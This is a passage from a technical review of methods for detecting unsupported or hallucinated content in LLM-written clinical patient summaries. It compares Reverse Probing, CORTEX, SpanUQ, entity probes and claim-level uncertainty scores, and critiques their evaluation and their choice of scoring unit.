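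A logistic regression on the ratios from all heads detected unsupported spans with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 when the test spans were marked in advance. GPT-4o supplied the labels. Training on question answering and testing on summarisation, or the reverse, lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.85. When the transferred classifier scored fixed windows of eight tokens, which can mix supported and unsupported text, the AUROC fell to 0.66. This last figure is more relevant to patient summaries, where the start and end of each error aren't known in advance.

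### Newer ways to compare the passes

Recent work has tested the comparison with less training and extended it to hidden states. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, averaged PMI over each sentence and flagged sentences with low values. On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers, summaries and descriptions of data, this method had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 across six scoring models, compared with 0.60 to 0.67 for perplexity. None of the six had written the texts, so the comparison can be useful for checking another model's writing. But an LLM that judged each sentence directly did better, at 0.85.

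Bouke's AUROC was only 0.60 on a second benchmark, which tests short answers to factual questions. A model can often answer such questions from its training, so removing the source changes little. This should be less of a problem for patient summaries because a model can't learn a patient's history from training, though it can still predict common doses and standard advice.

*CORTEX* is closer to Reverse Probing because it trains a classifier to score tokens. It subtracts the hidden state without the source documents from the hidden state with them, which gives a difference Δhᵢ for each token. This keeps the full list of numbers from the model's final layer, while Reverse Probing keeps only summary statistics from a single pass. A second feature deals with facts that the text has already mentioned:

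cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · Δhⱼ, summed over the earlier tokens of the answer

When "metoprolol" appears a second time, Δhᵢ might be small because the name is already in the text. But if the model attends to the first mention, which the record changed a lot, cᵢ will be large, so the classifier can learn that the token has indirect support. A final step smooths the scores across neighbouring tokens.

On RAGTruth's question-answering texts, with Qwen3 8B as the scoring model, *CORTEX* had an AUPRC of 0.47 with Δhᵢ alone, 0.53 with cᵢ added and 0.59 after smoothing. The best competing method, which used only the pass with the documents, reached 0.46. Δhᵢ alone added little, and most of the improvement came from adding cᵢ and smoothing. The classifier also had 4,530 labelled answers to learn from, far more than the 200 annotated patient summaries.

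*LUMINA* (2025) also scores tokens, by comparing a model's use of the documents with its use of internal knowledge. It treats a token as suspicious if internal knowledge dominates, so it would miss the wrong metoprolol dose, which comes from the record.

A more targeted test changes one fact in the record instead of removing the whole record. To find omissions, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces a fact in the source and measures how much the average log-probability of a fixed summary falls. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably left the fact out.

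The same kind of edit could expose a dose copied from the wrong drug. If changing simvastatin's dose in the record makes the "40" after "metoprolol" much less probable, while changing metoprolol's dose doesn't, the scoring model is connecting the number to the wrong drug. The test would require extra model passes for every fact tested and software to identify which facts to change.

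## How well does Reverse Probing work, and what do its results show?

Xiao and colleagues tested Reverse Probing on Hegselmann's 100 doctor-written and 100 LLM-written summaries. In the doctors' summaries, it found unsupported tokens much better than eight other uncertainty methods, but its lead was far smaller in the LLMs' summaries. The comparison gave Reverse Probing an advantage because it was trained on the experts' labels and most of the other methods were not.

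### The main results

The six scoring models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and three models with extra biomedical training: BioMistral 7B, OpenBioLLM 8B and OpenBioLLM 70B. For each model, Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the summaries in a set and tested them on the other 20%.

No existing uncertainty method targets clinical summaries, so the comparison uses eight general methods adapted to score finished text. The table shows the AUPRC of each method with BioMistral 7B as the scoring model.

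| Method | Signal | Doctor-written | LLM-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | about 0.073 | about 0.021 |
| Token entropy | spread of the prediction at each token | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Attention chain | attention to influential earlier tokens | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| Semantic energy | logits | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| Uncertainty-aware heads | selected attention heads | 0.081 | 0.058 |
| Sliding-window entropy | entropy averaged over nine tokens | 0.090 | 0.068 |
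| Semantic entropy | variation among ten explanations of a sentence | 0.087 | 0.105 |
| Semantic entropy probes | hidden states | 0.131 | 0.108 |
| Decomposing uncertainty | variation among predictions for clarified inputs | 0.083 | 0.132 |
| Reverse Probing, XGBoost | 454 features | 0.548 | 0.232 |
| Reverse Probing, CatBoost | 454 features | 0.518 | 0.281 |

Reverse Probing did best with Mistral 7B, reaching an AUPRC of 0.602 on the doctor-written summaries, compared with 0.092 for the strongest baseline on that model. Across the six models, its AUPRC on these summaries was 2.9 to 6.6 times that of the strongest baseline, but on the LLM-written summaries it was only about 1.06 to 2.1 times as high.

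The large ratios partly reflect how weak the baselines were. An AUPRC of 0.092 is barely above the 0.073 that random scores would give, so almost any useful detector would score several times higher.

Compared with random scores, Reverse Probing did better on the LLM-written summaries than on the doctors' text. Its best AUPRC on the LLM-written summaries, 0.307, is about 15 times the random value, while its 0.602 on the doctors' text is about 8 times the random value. But these multiples assume that unsupported text was as prevalent in the test summaries as in the full sets, and one result casts doubt on this. On the LLM-written summaries, token entropy ranked BioMistral's tokens worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.44, yet its AUPRC was 1.8 times the expected random value. This could be because a few unsupported tokens ranked near the top by chance, or because the test summaries had more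 unsupported text than average.

Reverse Probing still misses many errors. With BioMistral and XGBoost, the F1 score was 0.48 on the doctors' summaries and 0.31 on the LLM-written ones. If precision and recall were both 0.31, the detector would find about one of the three unsupported tokens in a typical LLM-written summary and wrongly flag two supported ones. The AUROC of 0.88 on the same LLM-written summaries makes the detector look much better.

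The higher scores are also for the less useful task, because a hospital checking LLM-written text needs to find mistakes, and unsupported details in doctors' summaries are usually correct.

### Cost

Reverse Probing took about 17 minutes to process 100 summaries on one Nvidia B200 GPU, although the paper also reports a time of under 10 minutes. Semantic entropy, its probes and the decomposition method each took 7 to 8 hours. Uncertainty-aware heads took about an hour and a half, and the other single-pass methods took 5 to 10 minutes. Reverse Probing is therefore about 25 times as fast as repeated sampling, but takes two or three times as long as the simplest scores.

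The comparison is unfair to the semantic entropy probes, because most of their 7 to 8 hours goes to creating training labels, which only has to be done once. The figure for Reverse Probing leaves out the time annotators spent on its labels, which is also one-time work.

Even 17 minutes is only about 10 seconds per summary, which is fast enough for many hospital uses. But the hospital would need access to the scoring model's hidden states and attention, so it couldn't use a model available only through a company's text interface.

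### Which signals helped

Xiao and colleagues measured how much the classifiers relied on each feature. The energy difference ΔE was the most consistently important across models, followed by the neighbourhood features, but the order differed between the doctors' summaries and the LLMs'. On the doctors' summaries, the most important features were the average probability of the five tokens on either side and how much the probabilities varied within seven tokens on either side. ΔE and the change in the token's probability became more important on the LLMs' summaries.

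Their explanation is that unsupported text in doctors' summaries forms longer clusters, while LLM errors depend more on how the record changes the prediction. The first claim fits the span lengths. Assuming an average summary length of 145 tokens, unsupported spans average about 3.7 tokens in doctors' summaries and 2.6 in LLMs' summaries.

The importance of ΔE is hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues read a large positive value as a sign that the record made the prediction less peaked, but this doesn't follow from the formula, because energy can change while the probabilities stay the same. ΔE also doesn't depend on which word was written, so the classifier may have learned partly where errors tend to occur, such as where a writer would normally consult the record. A simple test of this would be to replace a correct "left" with "right" in a summary and see how much the score rises.

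Importance rankings can also mislead when features overlap. Two features in the larger sets, the entropy difference and the "information gain" from the record, are the same number with opposite signs. A decision tree can use either one, so the entropy difference may look less important than it is.

The feature sets of different sizes give another view. The table shows the AUPRC of XGBoost on the doctor-written summaries.

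| Scoring model | 93 features | 120 | 204 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.602 |
| BioMistral 7B | 0.430 | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.474 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.511 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.460 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.323 | 0.393 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.313 | 0.350 |

Going from 120 to 204 features, which adds PMI, raised the AUPRC by at most 0.02. The largest set adds only more detail from inside the model, with no new comparisons between the passes, and raised the AUPRC by 0.03 to 0.11.

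Xiao and colleagues report that distributional and medical-knowledge features dominate the rankings, but they also conclude that deeper internal signals carry most of the useful information. Both could be true if hundreds of hidden-state and attention features each contribute a little, because their combined contribution could be large even if none ranks highly on its own.

All four feature sets include some comparison between the passes, so we can't tell from these results how much the second pass contributes. The most informative missing experiment would be to train the same classifiers without any feature from the pass that omits the record. If the AUPRC hardly fell, the method's central idea would be contributing little to its performance. A second useful experiment would be to keep only the type and frequency of each word, because medical-knowledge features are among the most important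 and some of them don't need a language model.

### Why did the larger models do worse?

The two 70B models had the lowest AUPRCs on both sets of summaries. On the doctors' summaries, their best AUPRCs were 0.36 and 0.39, while the smaller models reached 0.50 to 0.60. On the LLMs' summaries, the 70B models reached 0.19 and 0.21, and the smaller ones 0.28 to 0.31.

Xiao and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Larger models may be overconfident in every context, which would leave less difference between supported and unsupported tokens. Their uncertainty signals may also be spread over more layers, so a feature set that samples a fixed number of layers could miss some of them.

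The paper's results count against the second hypothesis, because the 70B models still did much worse with the largest feature set, which covers all 80 of their layers. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since that set has 886 features for the 70B models and only 454 for the smaller ones. But the 70B models also trail by more than 0.12 with the 93-feature set, which is the same for every model. Overconfidence remains possible, but Xiao and colleagues didn't measure it separately.

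They also suggest that biomedical training makes a model more confident about medical content and so hides its uncertainty. The evidence for this is mixed. On the doctors' summaries, each general model beat the biomedical model of the same family and size, but on the LLMs' summaries, the biomedical models won two of the three comparisons, by margins of about 0.01.

The best scoring model, Mistral 7B, is a base model, while both Llama models are instruction-tuned. This fits an argument by Yona and colleagues, who cite growing evidence that models have well-calibrated uncertainty after their initial training and that later training to follow instructions makes them overconfident. A single base model is weak evidence, but scoring the same summaries with the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would be an easy test.

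All six models belong to the Mistral and Llama families and date from 2023 or 2024. It is unknown whether current models would do better or worse as scoring models.

### How much can 20 test summaries show?

A fifth of each set is 20 summaries, which at the average rates would contain about 57 unsupported spans if doctors wrote them and 23 if LLMs did. If a detector finds 12 of 23 spans, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 33% to 71%, even if the spans are independent. A 6% lead over the strongest baseline could easily disappear with another set of test summaries.

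The number of errors also depends on which LLMs wrote the test summaries. *Medical Expert Annotations of Unsupported Facts in Doctor-Written and LLM-Generated Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a data file that stores the summaries in blocks of 20, one for each writing set-up. The first block contains 52 unsupported spans and the last contains only 8. If the test set were the last fifth of the file, unshuffled, it would contain only GPT-4's summaries and those 8 spans. This is unlikely because the baselines' AUPRCs are fairly high, and they would probably be lower if unsupported tokens were so rare.

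Because Xiao and colleagues did not split the data by record, some records in the LLM-written set are almost certainly on both sides. (Without shuffling, every test record would also appear four times in the training data.)

It is hard to tell how much this helped. The classifier isn't given the words themselves, so it can't memorise that "1000 mg" was wrong. But a token's frequency, its type, and the size of its hidden states at every layer could together roughly identify a phrase, so the classifier might recognise an unsupported statement that two LLMs both made about a patient. The doctor-written set has only one summary per record, so this problem doesn't affect the 0.602.

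The description of the testing is also unclear. After the 80/20 split, Xiao and colleagues report "5-fold cross-validation on test sets", which could mean at least three things:

- They repeated the 80/20 split five times, so that each summary was in the test data once. The results would then cover all 100 summaries in a set, with 286 or 114 unsupported spans.
- They trained a classifier once and averaged its results over five parts of the 20 test summaries.
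- They trained new classifiers within the 20 test summaries, using 16 for training and 4 for testing each time.

The first is the usual meaning of cross-validation and would make the evidence much stronger, but it would not solve the problem of shared records unless all summaries of a record stayed in the same fold.

The paper compares the six models using the best classifier and feature set for each, chosen after testing, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic. For Llama 3.1 8B on the LLM-written summaries, the best combination was CatBoost with 204 features, which scored 0.276. XGBoost scored only 0.148 with the same features, and CatBoost scored 0.225 with the largest feature set. A user choosing in advance would have had no reason to expect the best combination to score highest. Such a large difference between two similar classifiers also suggests that the scores are unstable.

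On the doctors' summaries, the AUPRC of XGBoost and CatBoost usually differed by less than 0.05, and every combination of model, classifier and feature set scored at least 0.29. Reverse Probing's lead over the baselines on these summaries is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Were the baselines a fair comparison?

Reverse Probing learned from the experts' labels on 80 summaries per set, or about 850 unsupported tokens for the doctors' text. Most of the baselines used no expert labels. The semantic entropy probes were trained, but to predict the semantic entropy of each sentence. Part of Reverse Probing's lead could therefore come from learning what the annotators tend to mark. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the same labels, with only the baselines' scores, such as token entropy, energy and sliding-window entropy, as features.

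Semantic entropy had a further handicap. Xiao and colleagues expected unsupported sentences to get more varied explanations, but they gave each sentence only one score. A rough calculation shows how much this limits a token-level test. Suppose that a sentence has 15 tokens and that each flawed sentence contains one unsupported span of average length. Even a perfect sentence score would then have a token-level precision of only

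- 3.7 / 15 = 25% for the doctors' summaries
- 2.6 / 15 = 17% for the LLMs' summaries

Its AUPRC would be about 0.25 or 0.17, well below Reverse Probing's best results, even though it never chose the wrong sentence. Semantic entropy's low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether it could direct a reader to the right sentence. The results may also contain a copying error, because the paper lists the same AUROC and the same AUPRC, to four decimal places, for semantic entropy with BioMistral 7B and with OpenBioLLM 8B on the LLM-written summaries.

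The more serious gap is that none of the baselines checks the summary against the record as a careful reader would. Hegselmann and colleagues used GPT-4 this way, and its F1 scores of 0.20 and 0.16 were lower than those of Reverse Probing with BioMistral. But GPT-4 was scored on spans and Reverse Probing on tokens, and GPT-4, unlike Reverse Probing, had not trained on 80 labelled summaries. A current LLM would probably also do better than GPT-4.

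*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* ran a more practical test of detectors that read the record. Llama 3.1 8B wrote patient summaries from BHCs, then revised them using a detector's flags. Two clinicians counted the unsupported and contradicted facts that remained.

| Summaries by Llama 3.1 8B | Errors |
|---|---|
| Original | 29 |
| Revised without a detector | 31 |
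| Revised with a program that compares medical terms | 25 |
| Revised with an LLM prompted to find errors | 22 |

The counts are small and don't show how often each detector flagged the right words, but they suggest that even simple detectors can help on this task without access to a model's internals. Using Reverse Probing's flags in the same revision process would show whether its extra complexity is worthwhile.

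The evaluation also lacks a comparison with trained text classifiers. *CuraView* (2026) trained Qwen3 14B, an open LLM, to find hallucinations in discharge summaries. In 25 summaries written by Meditron 7B, a medical LLM, the trained detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of those as invented facts. No doctor checked these flags, so they don't show how accurate the detector is. But the same kind of model could be trained on Hegselmann's labels, which would allow a fair comparison with Reverse Probing.

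The LLM-written set may also be a poor guide to newer writing models. Only 7 of its 114 errors contradict the record, compared with 8 of 29 in the summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers trained that model to prefer its revised summaries, total errors fell to 15, but the number of contradictions stayed at 8. Different annotators counted these errors, which may explain part of the difference. If newer models' errors are mostly contradictions rather than additions to the record, a classifier trained on Hegselmann's labels will have seen few examples of the errors it needs to find. Xiao and colleagues did not relate their scores to the eleven error labels, so we don't know how well Reverse Probing finds contradictions or wrong doses even in the existing sets.

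### Is the score the model's uncertainty?

Xiao and colleagues call their goal "fundamentally distinct" from hallucination detection. In their view, a hallucination detector judges whether a text is wrong, while Reverse Probing measures how a model's internal state responds to unsupported facts. They can support this distinction by noting that nearly all the features come from the scoring model, whose weights are frozen. If a classifier can use these features to find unsupported tokens, the features must contain some information about whether the record supports a token.

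That last step is sound, apart from the contribution of features like word frequency. But information in a model's internal state isn't necessarily uncertainty. A classifier could probably learn to identify drug names from the same hidden states, and no one would call its output the model's uncertainty about drugs.

Yona and colleagues, whom Xiao and colleagues cite for the distinction between intrinsic and linguistic uncertainty, define it more strictly. *Intrinsic* uncertainty about an answer reflects how likely the model is to give a conflicting answer when asked again. *Linguistic* uncertainty is what the model expresses in words, such as "I might be mistaken". They call a model faithful if the two match. A faithful model can still be wrong, but its wording shows how consistent its answers are.

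Reverse Probing trains its classifier to predict the annotators' marks, which are the same for all six scoring models, so its scores do not measure intrinsic uncertainty in this sense. Suppose a scoring model would write "1000 mg" in every sample, although the record gives no dose. The model's intrinsic uncertainty is close to zero, but training rewards the classifier for giving the dose a high score because the annotators marked it. If the annotators had followed rules that accepted the dose as reasonable advice, the classifier would have learned to give it a low score, even though the scoring model was the same.

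The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues are closer to the definition because they learn to predict how much the model's own answers vary. Xiao and colleagues could test their scores against a similar target. The scoring model would continue the summary 20 times from just before each drug, dose or side of the body, with the record in the prompt. If the scores measure the model's uncertainty, they should be high where the continuations conflict, including at words the annotators accepted.

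The scoring models also didn't write the summaries, so the score is closer to a second opinion than to self-assessment.

Yona and colleagues' argument has limits when applied to summaries, because their paper deals with short factual questions that a model answers from memory and explicitly excludes long texts and contradictions of a source. They suspect that models can't reliably separate what they know from what they don't. In the question-answering studies they review, confidence scores typically have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. A model at 0.85 still has to withhold about 28%, and the share withheld becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

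Reverse Probing's AUROCs of up to 0.94 don't refute this. The evidence for a patient's dose is in the record, so a detector can check for a mismatch between the summary and the record without measuring the limits of the model's memory. This advantage comes from the task, so any method with access to the record shares it.

Yona and colleagues also differ from Hegselmann's annotators on hedged statements. Yona's group counts only confident errors as hallucinations, so it would not count a wrong "possibly a mild pneumonia" if the hedge matched the model's own uncertainty. The annotators would still mark "mild" if the record gave no severity, and Reverse Probing learns from their marks.

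What Reverse Probing is called affects what it should be compared with. Entropy and semantic entropy are the natural comparisons for a measure of uncertainty. If Reverse Probing is a trained detector of unsupported text, it should be compared with the best LLM that reads the record and with text classifiers trained on the same labels. *Confidence Is Not Probability* starts from the premise that token-level confidence doesn't show whether a clinical summary is correct. Reverse Probing's success with expert labels is compatible with that premise, since its unsupervised baselines did little better than guessing on the doctors' text.

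## Should the score attach to a token, an entity, a span or a claim?

Reverse Probing scores single tokens, but it learned from the marks of annotators who were looking for wrong facts, such as an incorrect dose or diagnosis. Other detectors score named entities, spans or whole claims. The choice of unit affects what a reader sees highlighted, and some units can't represent certain errors.

### What each unit captures

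Scoring tokens requires no further segmentation, because the scoring model's tokenizer has already divided the text. Every word gets a score at an exact position. However, few tokens express a claim on their own. For example, a reader can't judge whether "40" is right or wrong without knowing which drug it belongs to.

Entities are names, dates, numbers and similar expressions. Software can find them fairly easily and look them up, but words such as "mild" are not entities. "Unsupported word" was the most common label in Hegselmann's summaries, and many of these errors would fall outside any entity. HalluEntity's broader definition would include these words, but many of its units contain no fact.

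A span can hold a complete fact, such as "aspirin 81 mg". But a person or program has to find the span first, and separate facts don't always fit into separate spans. "Metoprolol 25 mg twice a day" contains two facts, the drug's dose and its frequency. Both facts involve the word "metoprolol", and a continuous span that covers the drug and its frequency also has to include the dose.

Claims are complete statements, so a clinician can check them against the record, but an LLM usually has to rewrite the text to extract them. For example, "Take it twice a day" might become "The patient should take metoprolol twice a day". The new wording doesn't match the summary, so software can't tell which words to highlight unless the LLM also records where the claim came from.

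*VeriFact* (2025), which checks LLM-written clinical text against patients' records, shows why rewriting text as claims can be worthwhile. When software split human-written text into sentences, 19.8% of the results made no checkable assertion, including fragments of lists, instructions and questions. Only 0.4% of the claims that an LLM extracted had this problem. It was rare in LLM-written text with either unit, but patient summaries contain many instructions, such as "Take aspirin 81 mg", which aren't statements until someone rephrases them. Claims are also smaller than sentences. The whole dataset yielded 9,108 claims and 4,182 sentences.

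### Probes for entities

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) targets entities because they have clear token boundaries. A detector can flag an entity while the LLM is still writing, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

To make the labels, the researchers had LLMs write long answers to questions about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or unclear. The researchers counted the unclear ones as hallucinated. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia text. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

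The simplest detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on each token's hidden state. A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the LLM's weights. Each entity gets the highest score among its tokens. Averaging would dilute the score in long terms, since only one token may be wrong, such as the last token of "born in 2002".

The table shows the AUROC with Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact is a set of general questions, and HealthBench contains medical questions that the researchers kept out of training.

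| Method | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The probes performed no worse on the medical questions, which is encouraging. But on HealthBench, the best probe still missed 29% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. The test also scored only the marked entities, so flags on other words didn't count as false alarms.

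A probe could also check another LLM's writing. Across five models, the AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when a probe scored another model's text instead of its own model's. Larger scoring models did better, the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues found with Reverse Probing, though the larger models' adapters also had more parameters. Probes transferred better from long texts to short ones than from short to long. On long texts, probes trained only on short trivia answers trailed those trained on long answers by about 0.10, while the gap in the other direction was under 0.05. Labels from short questions are easier to collect, but they are a poor substitute for labelled long texts.

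For clinical summaries, the main obstacle is that labels based on web searches don't measure whether the text matches the patient's record. A search can show that metoprolol is a real drug and that 40 mg is a possible dose, but not that this patient's record says 25 mg. Obeso and colleagues don't specifically target text that contradicts a source document. They also note that many errors lie in the relationship between two real entities, so there may be no false entity to find.

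### SpanUQ

*SpanUQ*, from July 2026, finds the spans and scores them in one step. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts, mostly factual questions, along with requests for explanations and biographies. They labelled the answers automatically:

1. An LLM writes one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then 20 more with random sampling.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the first answer into claims and records which characters each claim came from.
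3. For each claim, Claude judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
4. Software calculates the label from the samples that take a position:

label = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

If 12 samples support a claim, 3 contradict it and 5 don't mention it, the label is 3/(12 + 3) = 0.2. The second step keeps the link between a claim and its place in the text. The full dataset has about 293,000 labelled spans. About 62% of the labels are below 0.1 and 18% are above 0.9, so the samples usually either mostly support the first answer or mostly contradict it.

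Ignoring samples that don't mention a detail makes sense for questions, since a short answer may leave out a correct detail, but in a patient summary it could hide an invented one. Suppose the record gives no severity for a pneumonia, and only two of 20 sampled summaries mention one. If both say "mild", the label is 0. If no sample mentions severity, the span has no label and drops out of the dataset. Labels based on few samples are also fragile. When only two samples mention the detail, misjudging one changes the label by 0.5. The maximum change of 0.05 that Zhang and colleagues state holds only if all 20 mention it.

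The detector is a probe with about 25 million parameters, less than 0.2% the size of the main LLM in the study, Qwen3 14B. It averages the hidden states from three layers and passes them to 32 "span queries", an idea from software that finds objects in images. Each query outputs a start, an end, a probability that the span is real, and an uncertainty score. The queries run in parallel, so their spans can overlap. A second round refines the scores using the first round's results. The probe adds less than 3% to the time of a single pass through the LLM, but each LLM needs its own probe and its own labels.

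Across five LLMs, the AUROC for separating spans with labels above 0.5 from those with labels below it ranged from 0.908 to 0.944 in a single training run per model. Averaged over five runs, it ranged from 0.884 to 0.930.

The probe found the labelled spans with an F1 of 0.910 (precision 0.857, recall 0.970). The best simple alternative, a fixed-length sliding window, scored 0.653, and sentences scored 0.613. A standard named-entity recogniser scored only 0.396, which supports the argument that entities leave out many facts. But the matching rule was lenient, counting a predicted span as correct if its intersection over union with the labelled span was at least 0.3. For example, a predicted span of "metformin to 1000 mg" would match the label "1000 mg", because their intersection over union is 0.35 when measured in characters.

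### One score copied to every span

Zhang and colleagues also tested sequence-level scores by giving every span in an answer the same score. The next table shows the results for Qwen3 14B. The first two columns of results use the automatic labels. The last column uses 2,000 spans judged by humans, who found 18.6% of them wrong. It gives the percentage of wrong spans among those left after removing the most uncertain 20%.

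| Score | AUROC | Rank correlation | Wrong among the spans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 0.685 | 10.5% |
| Simple probe, given the correct spans | 0.881 | 0.575 | 12.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, copied to every span | 0.808 | 0.471 | 16.1% |
| Token entropy, averaged over the span | 0.603 | 0.097 | 15.2% |

SelfCheckGPT's AUROC of 0.808 looks respectable for a score that can't distinguish any two spans in the same answer. One reason is that it pools spans from all the answers, which rewards a score for recognising the worse answers. If a score shows only whether an answer belongs to the worse half, its AUROC is

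AUROC = (1 + T − F) / 2

where T is the share of all wrong spans that are in the worse answers, and F is the share of all correct spans that are in them. The table assumes that all answers have the same number of spans.

| Wrong spans in the worse answers | Wrong spans in the better answers | AUROC over all spans |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 0.81 |
| 48% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.59 |

The middle row uses real figures from SpanUQ's training data, where the average label was 0.48 in biographies of obscure people and 0.16 in those of famous people. A score that only recognised obscure people would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.68. If the summaries from one clinical LLM differ less in quality, as in the last row, a copied score loses most of this advantage. For someone reading a single text, it is more useful to know how often a score correctly ranks two spans from the same answer.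 SpanUQ correctly ranked 94% of the pairs in which one span had high uncertainty and the other low, while a copied score ties on every pair.

Another reason for SelfCheckGPT's high AUROC is probably that both it and the automatic labels measure disagreement among samples. Its AUROC on those labels was 0.2 higher than token entropy's, but when people judged the spans, it did slightly worse than token entropy (last column of the results).

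### How good are SpanUQ's labels?

The human judgements came from five independent annotators, who each checked 400 spans against outside sources. They agreed with the automatic labels on 89.4% of the spans, counting a label of 0.5 or more as "incorrect". Labelling every span correct would have produced 81.4% agreement, because that share of the spans was correct. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance, was 0.618. No two annotators judged the same span, so the study doesn't show how often annotators agree with each other.

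Of the 291 spans with high labels, 22.3% were correct. The researchers examined 45 of these correct spans and found that the samples did conflict in 40 of them. The LLM had been inconsistent, but its first answer happened to be right. The high labels on those 40 spans are reasonable as a measure of uncertainty but are false alarms for someone looking for errors.

Errors that the LLM repeats in every sample are a bigger problem, because their label is zero. The published counts imply that about 146 of the 372 wrong spans (39%) had labels below 0.5. About a quarter of all the errors had labels below 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hidden states may contain signs of uncertainty that the sampled texts don't show, but training still rewards the probe for giving these errors low scores.

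The dataset contains no clinical summaries, and the LLMs mostly answered from memory, so the results don't show whether a probe could learn to detect a mismatch with a patient's record.

### Claims or sentences?

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared claim and sentence scores that need only text sampled from a model. Five LLMs wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. An LLM graded each claim or sentence against Wikipedia.

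The simplest claim score compares the claim with m whole sampled answers:

confidence(claim) = (1/m) Σⱼ P(answer j entails the claim)

A second method builds a graph that links each claim from any of the answers to every answer that entails it, and scores each claim by how central it is in the graph. A third turns each claim into a question and checks whether repeated answers to it agree. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five LLMs for the best version of each method.

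| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims compared with whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Claims turned into questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best sentence-level method | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Bouchard and colleagues recommend comparing claims with whole answers, usually with about five samples. This method always scored within 0.01 of the best one. For an answer with 25 claims and five samples, it needs 6 extra LLM calls, compared with 16 for the graph method and 176 for the question method. If working with claims takes too much compute, they suggest comparing sentences with the sampled answers. They also warn that the scores are poorly calibrated.

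The gap between claims and sentences comes partly from the different items in the two tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method. In the biographies, 65–79% of the claims were correct, but only 35–53% of the sentences were, because one wrong detail can make a whole sentence incorrect. Subjective claims were also removed, while every sentence was kept. A cleaner test would use both methods to find the same marked words.

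The questions did poorly partly because a small claim often leads to a question with several right answers. "You take metoprolol" might become "Which drug do you take?", which has five correct answers for a patient on five drugs. Disagreement among the answers is then weak evidence of an error. Asking only one question per claim may also have hurt the results. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) adapted existing uncertainty methods to claims and found that averaging over five questions nearly always helped. Performance was still clearly lower than on short trivia questions.

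Separate questions can also add information that whole answers lack. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes an LLM that mistakes a person's profession and then invents a biography to match. Several samples can repeat the same false story, even though the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession. The method multiplies a score from the sampled answers by a score from separate questions, and carries uncertainty about one claim over to the next. Compared with using sampled answers alone, this raised the average AUROC across six LLMs from 0.833 to 0.864 on biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on more varied topics. The separate questions leave out the original context, so a clinical version would have to include the patient's record in the prompt.

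Splitting only some sentences into facts can save time. *AGSC* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a sentence whole if the other samples clearly support or contradict it. If the samples are mostly neutral but lean towards support or contradiction, it splits the sentence into facts. If they don't lean either way, it skips the sentence as irrelevant. This took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence, but the method then combines the results into one score for the whole text.

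Skipping neutral sentences would be risky in a patient summary, for the same reason as ignoring samples that don't mention a detail in SpanUQ's labels. If the other summaries don't mention the severity of a pneumonia, they neither support nor contradict "mild", so skipping them wouldn't lower its confidence. The score Bouchard recommends would give "mild" low confidence, but it would do the same to any correct detail that most summaries leave out. Checking claims against the record avoids both problems, because a severity that the record doesn't give or imply is unsupported by definition.

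### A drug, a dose and a frequency

Suppose a summary contains "Take metoprolol 40 mg twice a day". The record lists metoprolol 25 mg twice a day and simvastatin 40 mg, so only the dose is wrong.

| Unit | What receives a score | How the error appears |
|---|---|---|
| Token | each piece of "metoprolol", "40", "mg" and so on | a high score on "40", if the scoring model detects the mismatch |
| Entity | "metoprolol" and "40 mg" | possibly not at all, since the record contains both |
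| Span | "metoprolol 40 mg" and "twice a day" | a high score on the first span, without showing whether the drug or the dose is wrong |
| Claim | "The patient takes metoprolol", "The dose of metoprolol is 40 mg" and "The patient takes metoprolol twice a day" | the second claim contradicts the record |
| Sentence | the whole instruction | one high score for all three facts |

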